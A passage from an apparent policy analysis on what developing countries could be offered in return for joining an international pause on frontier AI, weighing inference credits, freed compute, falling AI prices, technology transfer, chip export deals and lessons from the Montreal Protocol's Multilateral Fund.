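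AI companies could also lower their prices in poorer countries, as Netflix and some cloud providers do. In January 2025 ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month everywhere, or at least 20% of average income in low-income countries. A company with idle chips gains from any sale above running cost, as long as its richer customers keep paying full price. But users can disguise their location with a virtual private network, so a large discount in Ethiopia might attract customers from Germany. No leading developer was charging less in poorer countries when Dennis and colleagues wrote in 2025. Credits are easier to control because the donor issues them to a named government, but the donor would still have to prevent resale to protect its full-price business.

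### The compute a pause would free

Chips are scarce partly because companies use so many for research and training. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) estimates from Anthropic's published figures that serving paying customers takes at most 27% to 38% of the company's compute spending. Epoch AI puts that spending at an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. So at least about $25 billion a year goes to other uses, some of which would continue during a pause.

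Larsen and Dean illustrate how a slowdown might change the way an AI company divides its compute. Their hypothetical company starts with 64% of its compute on research that makes models more capable and 19% on serving customers. After the change, research gets 19% and customers get 51%, about 2.7 times their earlier share. The proposal slows research without ending it, so a full pause could free more compute.

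In the same illustration, the share of compute used to check users' requests for misuse grows from 4% to 11%. That is about one unit of checking for every five units of service. A donor should include this checking in the cost of guaranteed access.

Chips freed from capability research help users only if they can be used to serve them. Whether they can is one of the main uncertainties in a model by Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University. In the model, an AI company starts with 50% of its compute on capability research, 5% on safety research and 45% on customers. A regulator wants more safety research and must take the compute for it from either customers or capability research. After 18 months at full speed, AI surpasses the best human experts and capability research is no longer needed. Gan compares one extreme in which customers can use all the freed compute, so their share rises to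 95%, with another in which they can use none of it and stay at 45%. At the model's baseline settings, it is better to take the compute from customers if their share could rise above 63.5% once research ends.

Gan does not model a pause, but a pause would free the same sort of compute earlier, with weaker models to run on it. Gan quotes Anthropic's stock market filing, in which the company describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it can direct to research or customers. But Anthropic also warns there that if its needs change, it could be left with infrastructure that does not suit them. Giving away chips that can't serve customers would cost very little, but those chips couldn't run models for a recipient country either.

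If the chips are suitable, companies will try to sell the extra capacity. The true cost of credits then depends on how much the companies could earn from that capacity. Gan cites estimates by Demirer and colleagues that a 1% cut in token prices raises the quantity sold by slightly more than 1% in the short run. If the figure is 1.1%, the industry would have to cut its prices by about 8% to sell 10% more tokens, and its revenue would rise by less than 1%. Extra capacity would be worth very little to the companies as a group, so they could give it to countries that were not going to buy it and lose little more than the running cost.

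A single company, however, might gain by selling its freed capacity, because it would keep all the revenue from an extra sale while its rivals shared the effect of lower prices. If companies competed freely, they would sell this capacity and prices would fall for everyone. That would not favour credits over cash, since cash would buy more inference too. Demand may also respond more strongly to prices over several years, which would make the capacity easier to sell and more expensive to give away.

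The freed compute would probably make up for only a small part of what users lose in a pause. Gan assumes that the value of AI services grows with the square root of their quality-adjusted quantity. Raising customers' share from 45% to 95% would then increase that value by about 45%, while the tenfold improvement in model quality that Gan assumes by the end of the research would more than triple it. These assumptions are not estimates, but they suggest why a recipient might want more than cheap access to old models.

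The increase would also happen only once. In Gan's baseline, installed compute doubles every six months. At that rate, Larsen and Dean's 2.7-fold increase equals less than nine months of ordinary growth. If a pause also capped chip production, demand could catch up with supply and make access expensive again. A donor that promised cheap access for 20 years might be able to afford it only in the early years.

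Some proposals would also restrict the models. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), an earlier MIRI research agenda, describes a "Halt" on both developing and deploying frontier systems. Companies might then have plenty of spare chips but only weaker models to offer.

### Dollars, tokens or a level of capability

A donor can promise AI worth a set amount of money, a set number of tokens, or a set amount of work at a given level of capability. These promises may start out equal in value, but their values diverge when prices change. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026, for Epoch AI) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. At that rate, it would fall about 2,200-fold over three years.

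The table shows what would happen to four yearly promises, each worth $100 million at the start, if that rate continued.

| Yearly promise | What the recipient gets after three years | List price by then |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million of credits | About 2,200 times as much work at the original level, or some better work | $100 million |
| A fixed number of tokens from the best model on sale | The same amount of text from a much stronger model | Whatever the best model then costs |
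| A fixed number of tokens from a named model | The same text from a model that is now out of date | About $81 million, if that model's own price falls 7% a year |
| A fixed amount of work at the original level | The same work, from whichever model does it most cheaply | About $45,000 |

The 7% figure comes from *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), which examines the prices that companies post for individual models. Companies rarely cut the price of an old model by much, even when a new one does the same work for far less. A contract that named an old model could therefore oblige the donor to keep supplying something nobody else wanted.

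The 13-fold rate is an average over several benchmarks, and Roodman and Bye found that costs fall more slowly over time. The cost of achieving a given score falls by 66% a quarter just after a model first reaches it, but by only 32% a quarter two years later. If a promise covered an older level of capability and the slower rate continued, the cost would fall about 100-fold in three years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance. Even a 3-fold yearly fall would let $100 million of credits buy nearly 30 times as much work after three years. If AI progress continued, recipients would therefore be better off asking for a dollar amount, while a donor could save a great deal by promising a fixed level of capability.

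Tokens are a poor measure of work because some models use many more tokens than others to finish the same task. Zhu could not establish that the quality-adjusted price per completed task had fallen, but the task data covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's lowest-cost frontier, so they don't refute Epoch's estimate.

### Whether prices would keep falling

All these estimates come from years in which companies kept releasing new models. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. If a pause had begun in between, OpenAI might never have trained Luna.

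Zhu's study suggests that new models caused most of the fall. It matched 21,024 posted prices with estimates of each model's capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token, adjusted for capability, fell by about 40% a year, and all of that came from the improving quality of the models on sale. Half of the total fall came in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 mini first entered the price index. Zhu's 40% is much smaller than Epoch's 13-fold fall, partly because Epoch tracks the lowest price for reaching a given score, while Zhu tracks list prices across the market.

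Prices for existing models might fall by more than the forecast 7% a year during a pause. Companies now compete by releasing better models, and during a pause they would have to compete more on the price of existing ones. The compute freed from training would also push prices down. But MIRI's draft would stop research on more efficient chips and better general-purpose training methods, and no newcomer could train a rival to the strongest existing models. The few companies that owned those models might therefore be able to keep their prices high.

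My best guess from this evidence would be a noticeable fall early in a pause and a slow one afterwards.

If the computing a dollar buys grew by 7% a year, $100 million of credits would buy only about 23% more after three years, and the four promises in the table would stay fairly close in value. Recipients would then have less reason to insist on dollars and more reason to hold out for a large volume.

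A pause would also make a capability promise easier to write, because the list of top models would stop changing. The contract could require a model at least as good as a named one, which is safer than relying on exact benchmark scores. Zhu found signs in six of nine benchmarks that the questions might have been in models' training data. Excluding those six barely changed the ranking of the models but greatly changed the estimated rate of price decline under two of the three statistical methods.

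### Whether access would be redundant

Compensation counts towards the participation condition only if the state would not have received it anyway. Companies already sell AI in most countries, and many models are free to download. Dennis and colleagues report that people in more than 150 countries had downloaded models such as Llama 2 hundreds of millions of times. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip are a year or less behind the frontier. A country that can afford commercial prices might therefore gain little from a guarantee beyond the discount on computing.

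Poorer countries have more to gain from cheap computing because even a free model needs a computer to run it, but falling prices have weakened this argument. In January 2025, a million input tokens and a million output tokens from Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about $18 in total. That was 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. If prices have since fallen at Epoch's average rate, the same amount of work at that quality now costs well under a dollar. But cost is still a serious barrier to using the best models, or to using any model on the scale of a national school system.

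A pause would make guaranteed access to the best closed models more valuable. At present, a country that can't afford the best models can wait about a year for a free one of similar quality, but only because developers keep training new open models. MIRI's draft would forbid even new training runs the size of DeepSeek-V3's, so the gap between open and closed models could last as long as the pause.

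A guarantee also has some value as insurance if the recipient believes it. Suppose a country spends $30 million a year on inference that is worth $60 million to it, and there is a 10% chance each year that its supplier will cut it off for the year. Removing that risk would be worth about $3 million a year, even without a discount on computing. This is small compared with the $80 million the country in the earlier example needed.

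Guaranteed access would add the most to what cash can buy if it covered models that their owners do not sell. But an owner may be withholding a model because it is dangerous, and a donor might then offer it only to vetted hospitals and laboratories, or only for a few narrow uses.

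## The case for technology transfer, hardware and research funding

A country with guaranteed access to AI depends on a model that someone else owns. The owner decides which languages the model handles well, what it refuses to do and who may alter it. Many governments want to make those decisions themselves, which takes equipment, skilled people and research institutes of their own. In their view, accepting access alone as compensation for a pause would mean agreeing to stay dependent on other people's models.

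### The argument from self-determination

Dennis and colleagues define technological self-determination as a country's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own needs and values, without undue outside control. They describe two dangers for countries that lack it. A state that controls the AI on which others depend could demand political concessions, as states that control oil or financial networks do now. A government with little AI expertise may also struggle to regulate the foreign systems its citizens use.

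Developing countries make the same argument at the United Nations, often through the Group of 77 (G77), a coalition that negotiates jointly and often speaks together with China. *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), which Uruguay delivered in May, says developing countries "must not remain mere consumers of AI technologies". The group wants technology transfer, joint research, AI that works in more languages, and better access to computing and to the large models on which developers build applications. In July, at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, Uruguay said on behalf of the G77 that the next divide would increasingly be over "the capacity to shape technology". The group asked for help that goes beyond isolated training courses and builds up universities, research centres and regulators.

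The co-chairs' summary of the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which delegations from 163 countries attended, stresses moving beyond access to AI towards the capacity to develop and govern it, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. In *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance July 2026* (2026), the South Centre, a think tank that developing countries run jointly, calls for a Global Fund on AI to help pay for infrastructure. The UN's telecommunications agency, ITU (2026), collected more than 1,500 written submissions before the meeting, in which governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

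Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, argue that export controls make countries less able and less willing to cooperate on AI safety. All these statements concern AI policy in general, so they are good evidence of what governments ask for but weaker evidence of what they would accept in return for a pause.

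A pause would make the demand for self-determination harder to dismiss. A country without a frontier model can now hope to build one. MIRI's draft treaty would take away that hope, while American and Chinese companies would keep the models they already have. Applying the same training limit to countries that start out very unequal would preserve that inequality, but technology transfer could narrow the gap in AI development below that limit.

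There is also a moral case. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, the philosophers Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. One of their historical examples happens to illustrate the difference between having access to a technology and knowing how to make it. The Chamberlens, a family of London surgeons, invented obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept the design secret for more than three generations. A woman in a difficult labour could benefit from the forceps only if a Chamberlen attended her. In 1723 the surgeon Jan Palfijn publicly demonstrated a similar device, and within a decade forceps were part of standard medical practice.

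Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also think technology can help the poor better than money can, because foreign aid often comes with conditions and distortions. They point to the benefits of telephones in low-income countries. But a telephone is a finished product, so that example supports access to AI at least as well as it supports technology transfer. Donors can attach conditions to equipment too. Dennis and colleagues warn that recipients could become more dependent if a donor withdrew promised resources, required them to use its companies' cloud services, or forbade them to develop competing models.

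### What could be transferred

The table lists the main things a donor could transfer and applies the limits in MIRI's draft. Other pause agreements might set different ones.

| Transfer | What it enables | Would the draft allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre on the country's territory | Running models under local law; jobs in building and operating it | Yes, under inspection |
| Chips | Running and adapting models; small training runs | Yes for members, with inspection of any group larger than 16 H100s |
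| Cloud computing | The same work on rented chips | Yes, within the same training limits |
| Staff training | Adapting, testing and regulating models | Yes, for permitted work |
| Datasets | Models that handle local languages, crops or diseases | Yes, within the training limits |
| Fine-tuning methods | Adapting an existing model to a new task | Existing methods, up to 10²³ FLOP |
| Training algorithms | Creating new models | Existing methods in small runs; no research on better general-purpose ones |

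Hardware gives a country independence only if the country controls it, and a foreign company may own even a data centre on the country's territory. Owning the chips gives the recipient more control, but chipmakers could build in restrictions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes two that are relevant to a pause. The first is a limit on how fast chips exchange data, which would make it hard to link them into a cluster for frontier training. This would suit a pause, and suppliers might then sell chips to countries that could not otherwise get them. The second would make a chip slow down or stop unless the supplier kept renewing a digital permission. This would help to enforce a pause, but the recipient would still depend on the supplier to keep its chips working.

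Adapting a model by fine-tuning takes little hardware. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a much smaller set of examples. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each token of text. For a model with 70 billion weights, the draft's cap of 10²³ FLOP would allow about 240 billion tokens, or roughly 2 million books by the conversion that Dennis and colleagues use. Sixteen H100s could do this training in ten weeks at full efficiency, though it would perhaps take two or three times as long in practice. Running the finished model for a whole population would take far more chips. But a country that wants a downloadable model to work in its own language may lack text and engineers more than hardware.

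Donors could pay for that text. Aya, a project of the AI company Cohere, collected training data in dozens of underrepresented languages. Developing countries also want control over data they already have, and the South Centre would treat it as a sovereign resource. One way to get that control is a data trust, which licenses data to AI developers in return for a share of their revenue. A pause would probably reduce that income, because companies would train fewer new models.

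A supplier cannot take back an engineer's skills the way it can cancel a cloud account. But skilled people may leave the country. Dennis and colleagues cite a finding that only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India in 2022 stayed there. A donor that paid for degrees without creating jobs might mostly train staff for companies abroad. A pause could reduce this emigration, since frontier developers would need fewer people to design new models.

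Unpublished training algorithms are the hardest item to justify in a pause package. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, notes that better algorithms halve the compute needed to train an equivalent model about every eight months. If a leading company's secret methods were two years ahead of the recipient's, sharing them would cut the compute the recipient needs to an eighth. A run at the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP could then produce a model that would otherwise have taken 8 × 10²⁴, in effect raising the limit eightfold for that country. Companies would also resist, because these methods are among their most valuable secrets.

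Some developing countries would like their own chip industry. Dennis and colleagues think assembling and packaging chips, or running data centres, is more realistic for most of them than manufacturing advanced chips. If a pause also capped chip output, even packaging plants would have a limited market.

These resources are worth more together, because a large gift of chips does little for a country without engineers to use them, and engineers need something to work on. This favours a package that begins with people and data, then adds hardware as the country finds uses for it.

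### Research funding

Research grants mainly pay for people's time, so they can build a country's abilities without giving it a large cluster of chips. At the 2025 price, $10 million would buy 320 H100s, which would last a few years. If a researcher costs $50,000 a year, the same money would employ 40 people for five years. A grant to a local institute also gives trained people a reason to stay.

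Funding safety research could benefit the donor as well as the recipient, because useful results might shorten the pause and reduce everyone's losses. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed an international AI Safety Project, similar to the physics laboratory CERN, that would give leading researchers computing resources and access to advanced models. The paper warned that the project might struggle to get enough access to models and might draw safety researchers away from frontier companies, where they could be more useful. A pause would ease the staffing problem, because those companies would not be building stronger models that needed urgent attention. Access could remain difficult, since MIRI's draft leaves that decision to each model's owner. A safety grant would therefore be worth much more if it included a right to examine frontier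 models.

National AI institutes could test the foreign models that their countries' hospitals and ministries rely on. Belfield suggests that such institutes might specialise, with one studying how models work internally and another measuring how much they help people misuse biology. The institutes could also train inspectors for the pause, which might make smaller countries more confident that the great powers were obeying it.

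Other grants could pay for narrow tools that MIRI's draft permits, such as ones that diagnose crop diseases or translate a neglected language. Donors could also offer prizes, or promise to buy a useful product if somebody develops it. Dennis and colleagues suggest both methods for directing AI towards problems in poorer countries.

The line between this work and frontier research is sometimes unclear. Training methods that need less data would help with languages that have little written text, but they could also make general-purpose models cheaper to train. Some narrow tools, such as software that helps design biological molecules, can themselves be dangerous. Even safety research can make models more capable. Researchers concerned with safety helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its behaviour, and OpenAI later used it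 to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT.

Whether a pause allows a grant should therefore depend on whether the results would help somebody train a stronger general-purpose model, rather than on the grant's title. A new collection of Yoruba text would rarely do that, but a new method for learning Yoruba from a tenth of the text probably would, so it should need approval before anyone works on it or publishes it.

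### How the ozone treaty paid for technology

The closest precedent for compensating countries with technology is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty that phased out CFCs and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer. India and China expected to need many more refrigerators, which then used CFCs, and were unwilling to join without help. In 1990 the treaty's members created the Multilateral Fund and set aside $160 million for its first three years, with up to $80 million more if countries such as India and China joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

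The Fund pays developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of doing without a banned chemical. For example, a factory that used a CFC to make insulating foam could switch to cyclopentane, which does not harm the ozone layer but catches fire easily. It then needed new equipment, better ventilation and fire protection. The Fund could pay for these and for retraining the workers, minus any savings from the change. The treaty's list of eligible costs also includes patents, research to adapt technology to local conditions, and plants that have to close early or stand idle. To discourage companies from building factories to claim money, the Fund refused to pay for converting capacity installed after 25 July 1995.

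Rich countries contribute the money, and a committee split equally between developed and developing countries decides how to spend it. The Fund has approved more than $4 billion in spending since 1991, and the treaty's members agreed on a budget of $965 million for 2024 to 2026. Some of the money pays for closures. In 2013 the committee agreed to give China up to $385 million to end its industrial production of HCFCs, which had replaced CFCs in many products but also damage the ozone layer.

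Countries have now phased out nearly 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals that the treaty controls. A 2022 scientific assessment for the UN projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. The Fund was only partly responsible. The treaty also restricted trade in these chemicals with non-members, which made staying outside expensive, and chemical companies were developing alternatives anyway.

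The main difference from a pause is that CFCs had substitutes. A refrigerator made without CFCs still keeps food cold, so the Fund could give a country nearly everything it would otherwise have lost. Existing models and narrow tools would replace only some of the abilities of an AI model that a pause prevents anyone from training, and nobody can supply a harmless substitute for the rest.

The Fund's accounting could still be useful. Suppose a national laboratory had to abandon a large general-purpose model and turned to diagnosing crop diseases. A pause fund could pay for new data, retraining and idle equipment, and could set a cut-off date so that nobody started a project just to claim compensation for cancelling it. But these costs would not reflect the value of the larger model the country gave up. A fund that paid only incremental costs would suit countries with AI projects to convert,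 but would give almost nothing to a country that had planned to buy AI from abroad.

Technology transfer was also safer in the ozone case than it would be for AI. Learning to make foam without CFCs does not help a factory cheat by using them, but someone who learns to adapt a large model learns part of how to train one.

Private ownership would be an obstacle to transferring AI technology, as it was under the Protocol. The Protocol's members are meant to transfer substitutes to developing countries on "fair and most favourable conditions", but companies owned much of the technology, and the Fund could pay for a licence only if the owner would sell one. Governments that promised AI know-how would need the agreement of the companies that hold it, or the legal power to compel them to share it.

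### What leading states offer now

The United States is organising foreign sales of complete AI systems under Executive Order 14320, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). Each package combines hardware, data, models, cybersecurity and applications for particular industries. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports* (2026) records 78 applications from groups of companies by the summer. In November the department selected the first 33 packages and said it would accept applications for specific export deals from the end of the month, the Chinese news agency 财联社 reported in *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026). The law firm Baker Botts explains in *U.S. Launches Call for Proposals for American AI Exports Program* that approved groups get faster export licence reviews and priority access to federal credit.

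These benefits go to American sellers, and the foreign buyer still pays. The programme could make a sale quicker or easier to finance, but only that improvement would count as compensation. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn the US government against using the programme merely to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway.

American strategy also conflicts with the argument from self-determination. Egan recommends keeping frontier training in the United States and its closest allies while supplying less powerful computing to other partners. Under this plan, good applications would reduce those partners' demand for their own frontier computing. The G77 could see that as the dependence it wants to escape. A pause would ease the conflict slightly, because the United States would have to give up frontier training too.

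The United Arab Emirates has a much larger deal than most countries could expect. Egan describes plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and for imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. If these were H100s running at full efficiency, one year's imports could reach MIRI's training limit in about half an hour, so the campus could operate during a pause only under close inspection. The United States is less generous elsewhere. Egan names Brazil as a country to draw closer through an AI partnership, but exporters have needed a licence to send it advanced chips since November, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), so a pause agreement that promised hardware would also have to promise the licence.

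China's language is closer to the G77's. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 makes "shared benefits" a basic principle, and Dennis and colleagues report that it includes support for AI infrastructure in poorer countries and access to AI products. China has since published an action plan on AI governance and proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. These broad commitments do not entitle any particular country to a set amount of equipment or training.

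Some Western offers have been grants. The US government pledged $100 million in 2024 for capacity-building and wider access to AI in developing countries. Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners had earlier committed £80 million to AI-driven development in Africa. For comparison, the compute used to train OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, cost an estimated $78 million.

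A pause bargain could turn offers like these into treaty rights and extend them to countries where companies see little profit. It would also add inspections and limits on training. If the United States and China paid into one fund, recipients would not have to choose sides. Some might not welcome this, since a country that both powers are courting can use each one's offer to seek better terms from the other.

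### Chips in return for regulation

Belfield proposes a reward for cooperation that would cost donors very little. A new International AI Agency would set safety standards and check whether each country's regulation of frontier AI met them. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that had passed this check. A country that failed could change its rules and try again. The agency would also help countries build skills and computing infrastructure, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency promotes peaceful nuclear technology.

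Only a few governments would need to enforce the agreement, because many steps in making advanced chips depend on just one to three companies. By contrast, each item of export-controlled nuclear equipment has 6 to 59 manufacturers. The proposal would not restrict ordinary computing, since the chips it covers make up less than 1% of even high-end chips.

Belfield acknowledges that the agreement would encourage smuggling and attempts to build rival chip industries, but replies that existing export controls already encourage both. Countries might resent a system that divides the world into approved and unapproved buyers. Belfield expects large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to object if they lost access. China might see the agreement as hostile, although it would offer China a way to regain access to chips it cannot now buy.

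For countries that cannot afford the chips, donors would have to add money or hardware, and the agency's help with skills would matter more than permission to import them.

Belfield designed the plan for a world in which frontier training continues under regulation, and a pause would weaken it in two ways. Approved countries could use their chips to run and adapt models but not to train frontier ones, so approval would be worth less. Losing approval would also take longer to hurt a country. Belfield argues that nobody can usefully stockpile advanced chips because new generations quickly make them obsolete. If a pause stopped research on better chips, the old ones would stay competitive until they wore out, and a country could buy several years' supply before breaking its promises. Suppliers could prevent this by releasing chips a few at a time, but the recipient would then depend on its suppliers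 for every delivery.

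## What developing countries would value

Developing countries ask for technology at the United Nations, but a government gives up nothing by asking. What it would accept in return for a pause depends on what it could do with the technology and what else it needs. The best evidence is how people use AI now, what governments buy with their own money, and what happened when donors gave other goods.

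### What stops people from using AI

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) has figures for most of the things people need before they can use AI.

| | Low-income countries | High-income countries | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with electricity | Less than half | Nearly everyone | 2023 |
| People who use the internet | About 25% | 93% | 2024 |
| Adults who own a mobile phone | 63% | 95% | 2024 |
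| Price of a typical smartphone | 60% of a month's income | 4% of a month's income | 2024 |
| Internet users who had adopted ChatGPT | 0.7% | Nearly 25% | April 2025 |

Together, the ChatGPT and internet figures imply that fewer than one person in 500 in low-income countries used ChatGPT in early 2025, compared with almost a quarter of people in high-income countries. The ChatGPT figures are more than a year old and leave out other chatbots.

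Use has grown since then, but it has grown faster in rich countries. According to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), 15.4% of working-age people in the Global South used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, against 27.5% in the Global North. The gap had widened from 9.8 to 12.1 percentage points since the first half of 2025. About 89% of people in the countries Microsoft counts as the Global South have electricity, so the average for that group is a poor guide to the poorest countries.

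In 2024, 563 million people in sub-Saharan Africa had no electricity, according to allAfrica's *Sub-Saharan Africa Accounts for 86% of Global Electricity Access Gap* (2026). The region was adding 42 million connections a year, but its population was growing by 38 million, so the number without power fell by only about 4 million a year. At that rate it would take 140 years to connect everyone. The pace may have improved since then, as Cozzi, Wetzel and colleagues report in *A record number of people in Africa gained electricity access in 2025* (2026).

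Some people with a phone and a signal still can't use a chatbot because they can't read well enough. As of 2022, 89% of ten-year-olds in sub-Saharan Africa could not read and understand a simple text. When the World Bank surveyed firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand, those not using AI mostly cited a lack of knowledge or the cost, and free credits would help only with the cost.

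Governments have little money to fix any of this. UN Trade and Development's *A World of Debt* (2025) put developing countries' net interest payments at $921 billion in 2024, and 61 of those countries were spending at least a tenth of government revenue on interest. In August, the head of the International Monetary Fund warned of what Xinhua's *Risk of falling behind on AI most profound in developing economies* (2026) called "mounting fiscal pressures". In *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, a November analysis for the Center for Global Development, Grigorian (2026) argues that high public debt leaves governments little room for expensive AI industrial policies, whose full cost is often hard to see. Grigorian thinks developing countries can still adopt existing AI if their governments govern better and make it easier for businesses to use the technology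 productively. Neither cash nor chips will directly bring about those changes.

### What governments ask for, what they pay for and what raises incomes

At the UN, the G77 asks for computing, technology transfer and trained people. But diplomats at a meeting about AI tend to ask for help with AI, and a finance minister from the same country might ask for debt relief.

Budgets are stronger evidence, because a government that buys one thing gives up another. Low- and middle-income countries spend roughly $5.4 trillion a year on public procurement, and AI is a small share of it, according to the Center for Global Development's *Helping LMICs Buy, Build, and Stimulate Quality AI Products and Services*. More than 80 countries had published a national AI strategy by mid-2026, but Rwanda was the only one of the 25 low-income countries that had. Some governments even tax the devices people need.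 When Kenya removed its 16% value added tax on mobile handsets in 2009, purchases more than tripled, but the government reinstated the tax in 2013.

A poor country's government may value AI but spend little on it because it has to pay teachers first. Compensation would be extra money, and existing budgets are only a rough guide to what the government would buy with it.

Even large countries with AI programmes do not always make hardware their first priority. India's government approved a national AI mission in 2024 with a budget of about 104 billion rupees (roughly $1.25 billion) over five years, and assigned about 44% of it to computing. Brazil's plan of the same year set aside about 23 billion reais (some $4 billion), with about 60% to help businesses innovate and only a quarter for infrastructure and AI development.

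There is still little evidence that AI raises incomes in developing countries. In the most optimistic scenario the World Bank cites, AI raises these countries' potential growth from 4.1% to 4.9% a year during the 2020s. If a pause removed that whole gain, GDP would be about 4% lower after five years. The actual loss would be smaller, because existing models would stay in use.

Some projects have done well. In Ghana, an AI maths tutor called Rori, used by text message on basic phones, produced nearly a year's worth of learning in eight months for about $5 per pupil. In Telangana, India, AI weather forecasts helped some farmers save as much as $560 each. But an AI assistant in Kenya that gave business advice over WhatsApp benefited only the small businesses already performing well. And only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency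 of care.

Cash has a longer record than in-kind benefits. In a Kenyan trial, a charity gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,000 poor households. In a 2022 paper, Egger, Haushofer and colleagues estimated that every dollar raised local economic output by about $2.50. The charity paid households directly, so the result does not carry over to payments to a finance ministry.

Proenca thinks poor countries should help their firms build up machinery that AI makes more productive, and that relying on a national fund that buys shares in AI companies would be a mistake. The argument assumes that robots will do much of the work. A pause would delay those robots, but a firm that can't get a loan for a tractor or a loom would still need capital, which neither inference credits nor AI shares would supply.

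### Two warnings from aid in goods

Tied aid must be spent on goods or services from the donor country. In a 1991 study for the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, Catrinus Jepma found that tying typically raised the cost of goods by 15% to 30%. At those mark-ups, $100 million of tied aid buys what $77 million to $87 million would buy on the open market. A later OECD study, *The Development Effectiveness of Food Aid* (2006), found that food shipped from the donor country cost about 50% more than food bought locally. Both figures are old, but the cause is simple. Sellers have little reason to cut prices for customers who can't go elsewhere.

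Inference credits that work only on the donor's own models would be tied aid in this sense. A country could not spend American credits on running a free Chinese or European model, even if it found that the model handled its language just as well. The World Bank lists several open models that developers can adapt, including Qwen, Mistral and Apertus. A fund could avoid much of the mark-up by honouring its credits at any approved supplier. Unlike food, though, credits may cost the donor far less than their list price.

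COVAX, an international scheme that bought and distributed Covid-19 vaccines, shows why the timing of in-kind benefits matters. It delivered nearly 2 billion doses by the end of 2023, but rich countries often donated doses that were close to expiry. In December 2021 alone, poorer countries refused more than 100 million doses, mainly because of their short shelf life, a UNICEF official told the European Parliament. Nigeria destroyed about a million expired doses that month. COVAX and two African bodies had just asked donors to send doses with at least ten weeks left and to give four weeks' notice. A government refuses a gift only if it expects the gift to be more trouble than it is worth, and a government that accepted these doses would have had to store them, then destroy them and explain to the public why.

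Unlike a vaccine, an AI model doesn't expire, and it can translate a letter as well in its tenth year as in its first. Its knowledge of the news becomes outdated, but developers can connect it to current documents. Old models are undesirable today mostly because better ones exist. Nobody would train a much better one during a pause that held, so existing models would lose value much more slowly than they do now. If the pause collapsed after two years, a country that had been promised a named model for 20 years would be left with one that had lost most of its value.

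Compute credits could expire before a country is able to use them. Suppose a country receives $20 million of credits a year for five years but needs the first three years to train staff and build its systems. If unused credits lapse each December, it loses $60 million of the $100 million. Letting the country save its credits would fix this at little cost to the donor, as long as the chips are still available later. The problem is harder to fix with hardware, because chips lose value while they sit in a warehouse until a power line is built.

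### Three countries

Credits are worth much more to some countries than to others, as a hypothetical comparison can show. A donor offers each of three countries inference credits with a list price of $100 million. As in the earlier example with idle chips, each dollar of credits costs 25 cents, or a full dollar if it replaces a sale. Cash would score $1.00 in the last column.

| Country | Inference it would have bought anyway | Value of each extra dollar of credits | Worth to the country | Cost to the donor | Worth per dollar of cost |
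|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income, with little electricity | None | 10 cents | $10 million | $25 million | $0.40 |
| Lower-middle-income, with a software industry | $30 million | 80 cents | $86 million | $47.5 million | $1.81 |
| Large, with its own AI programme | More than $100 million | No credits are extra | $100 million | $100 million | $1.00 |

The low-income country would probably rank cash first. It could spend the money on power lines, which would be useful whether or not AI arrived, and it has few people who could use the credits. It would prefer credits to cash only if it valued them at more than 25 cents per dollar.

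Tools for basic phones are the most likely way to reach that figure. The Center for Global Development argues that the discussion of Africa's AI gap focuses too much on new infrastructure and too little on existing text-message and voice lines. But these tools are so cheap that they wouldn't use up a large gift. At Rori's cost of $5 per pupil, a country with 4 million primary pupils could cover them all for $20 million a year. Some of the World Bank's other examples run offline on a phone and need no credits. More results as good as Rori's would therefore support funding particular projects more than they would support a large allowance of inference. Heavy, lasting use of a free service in a country this poor would be better evidence for credits.

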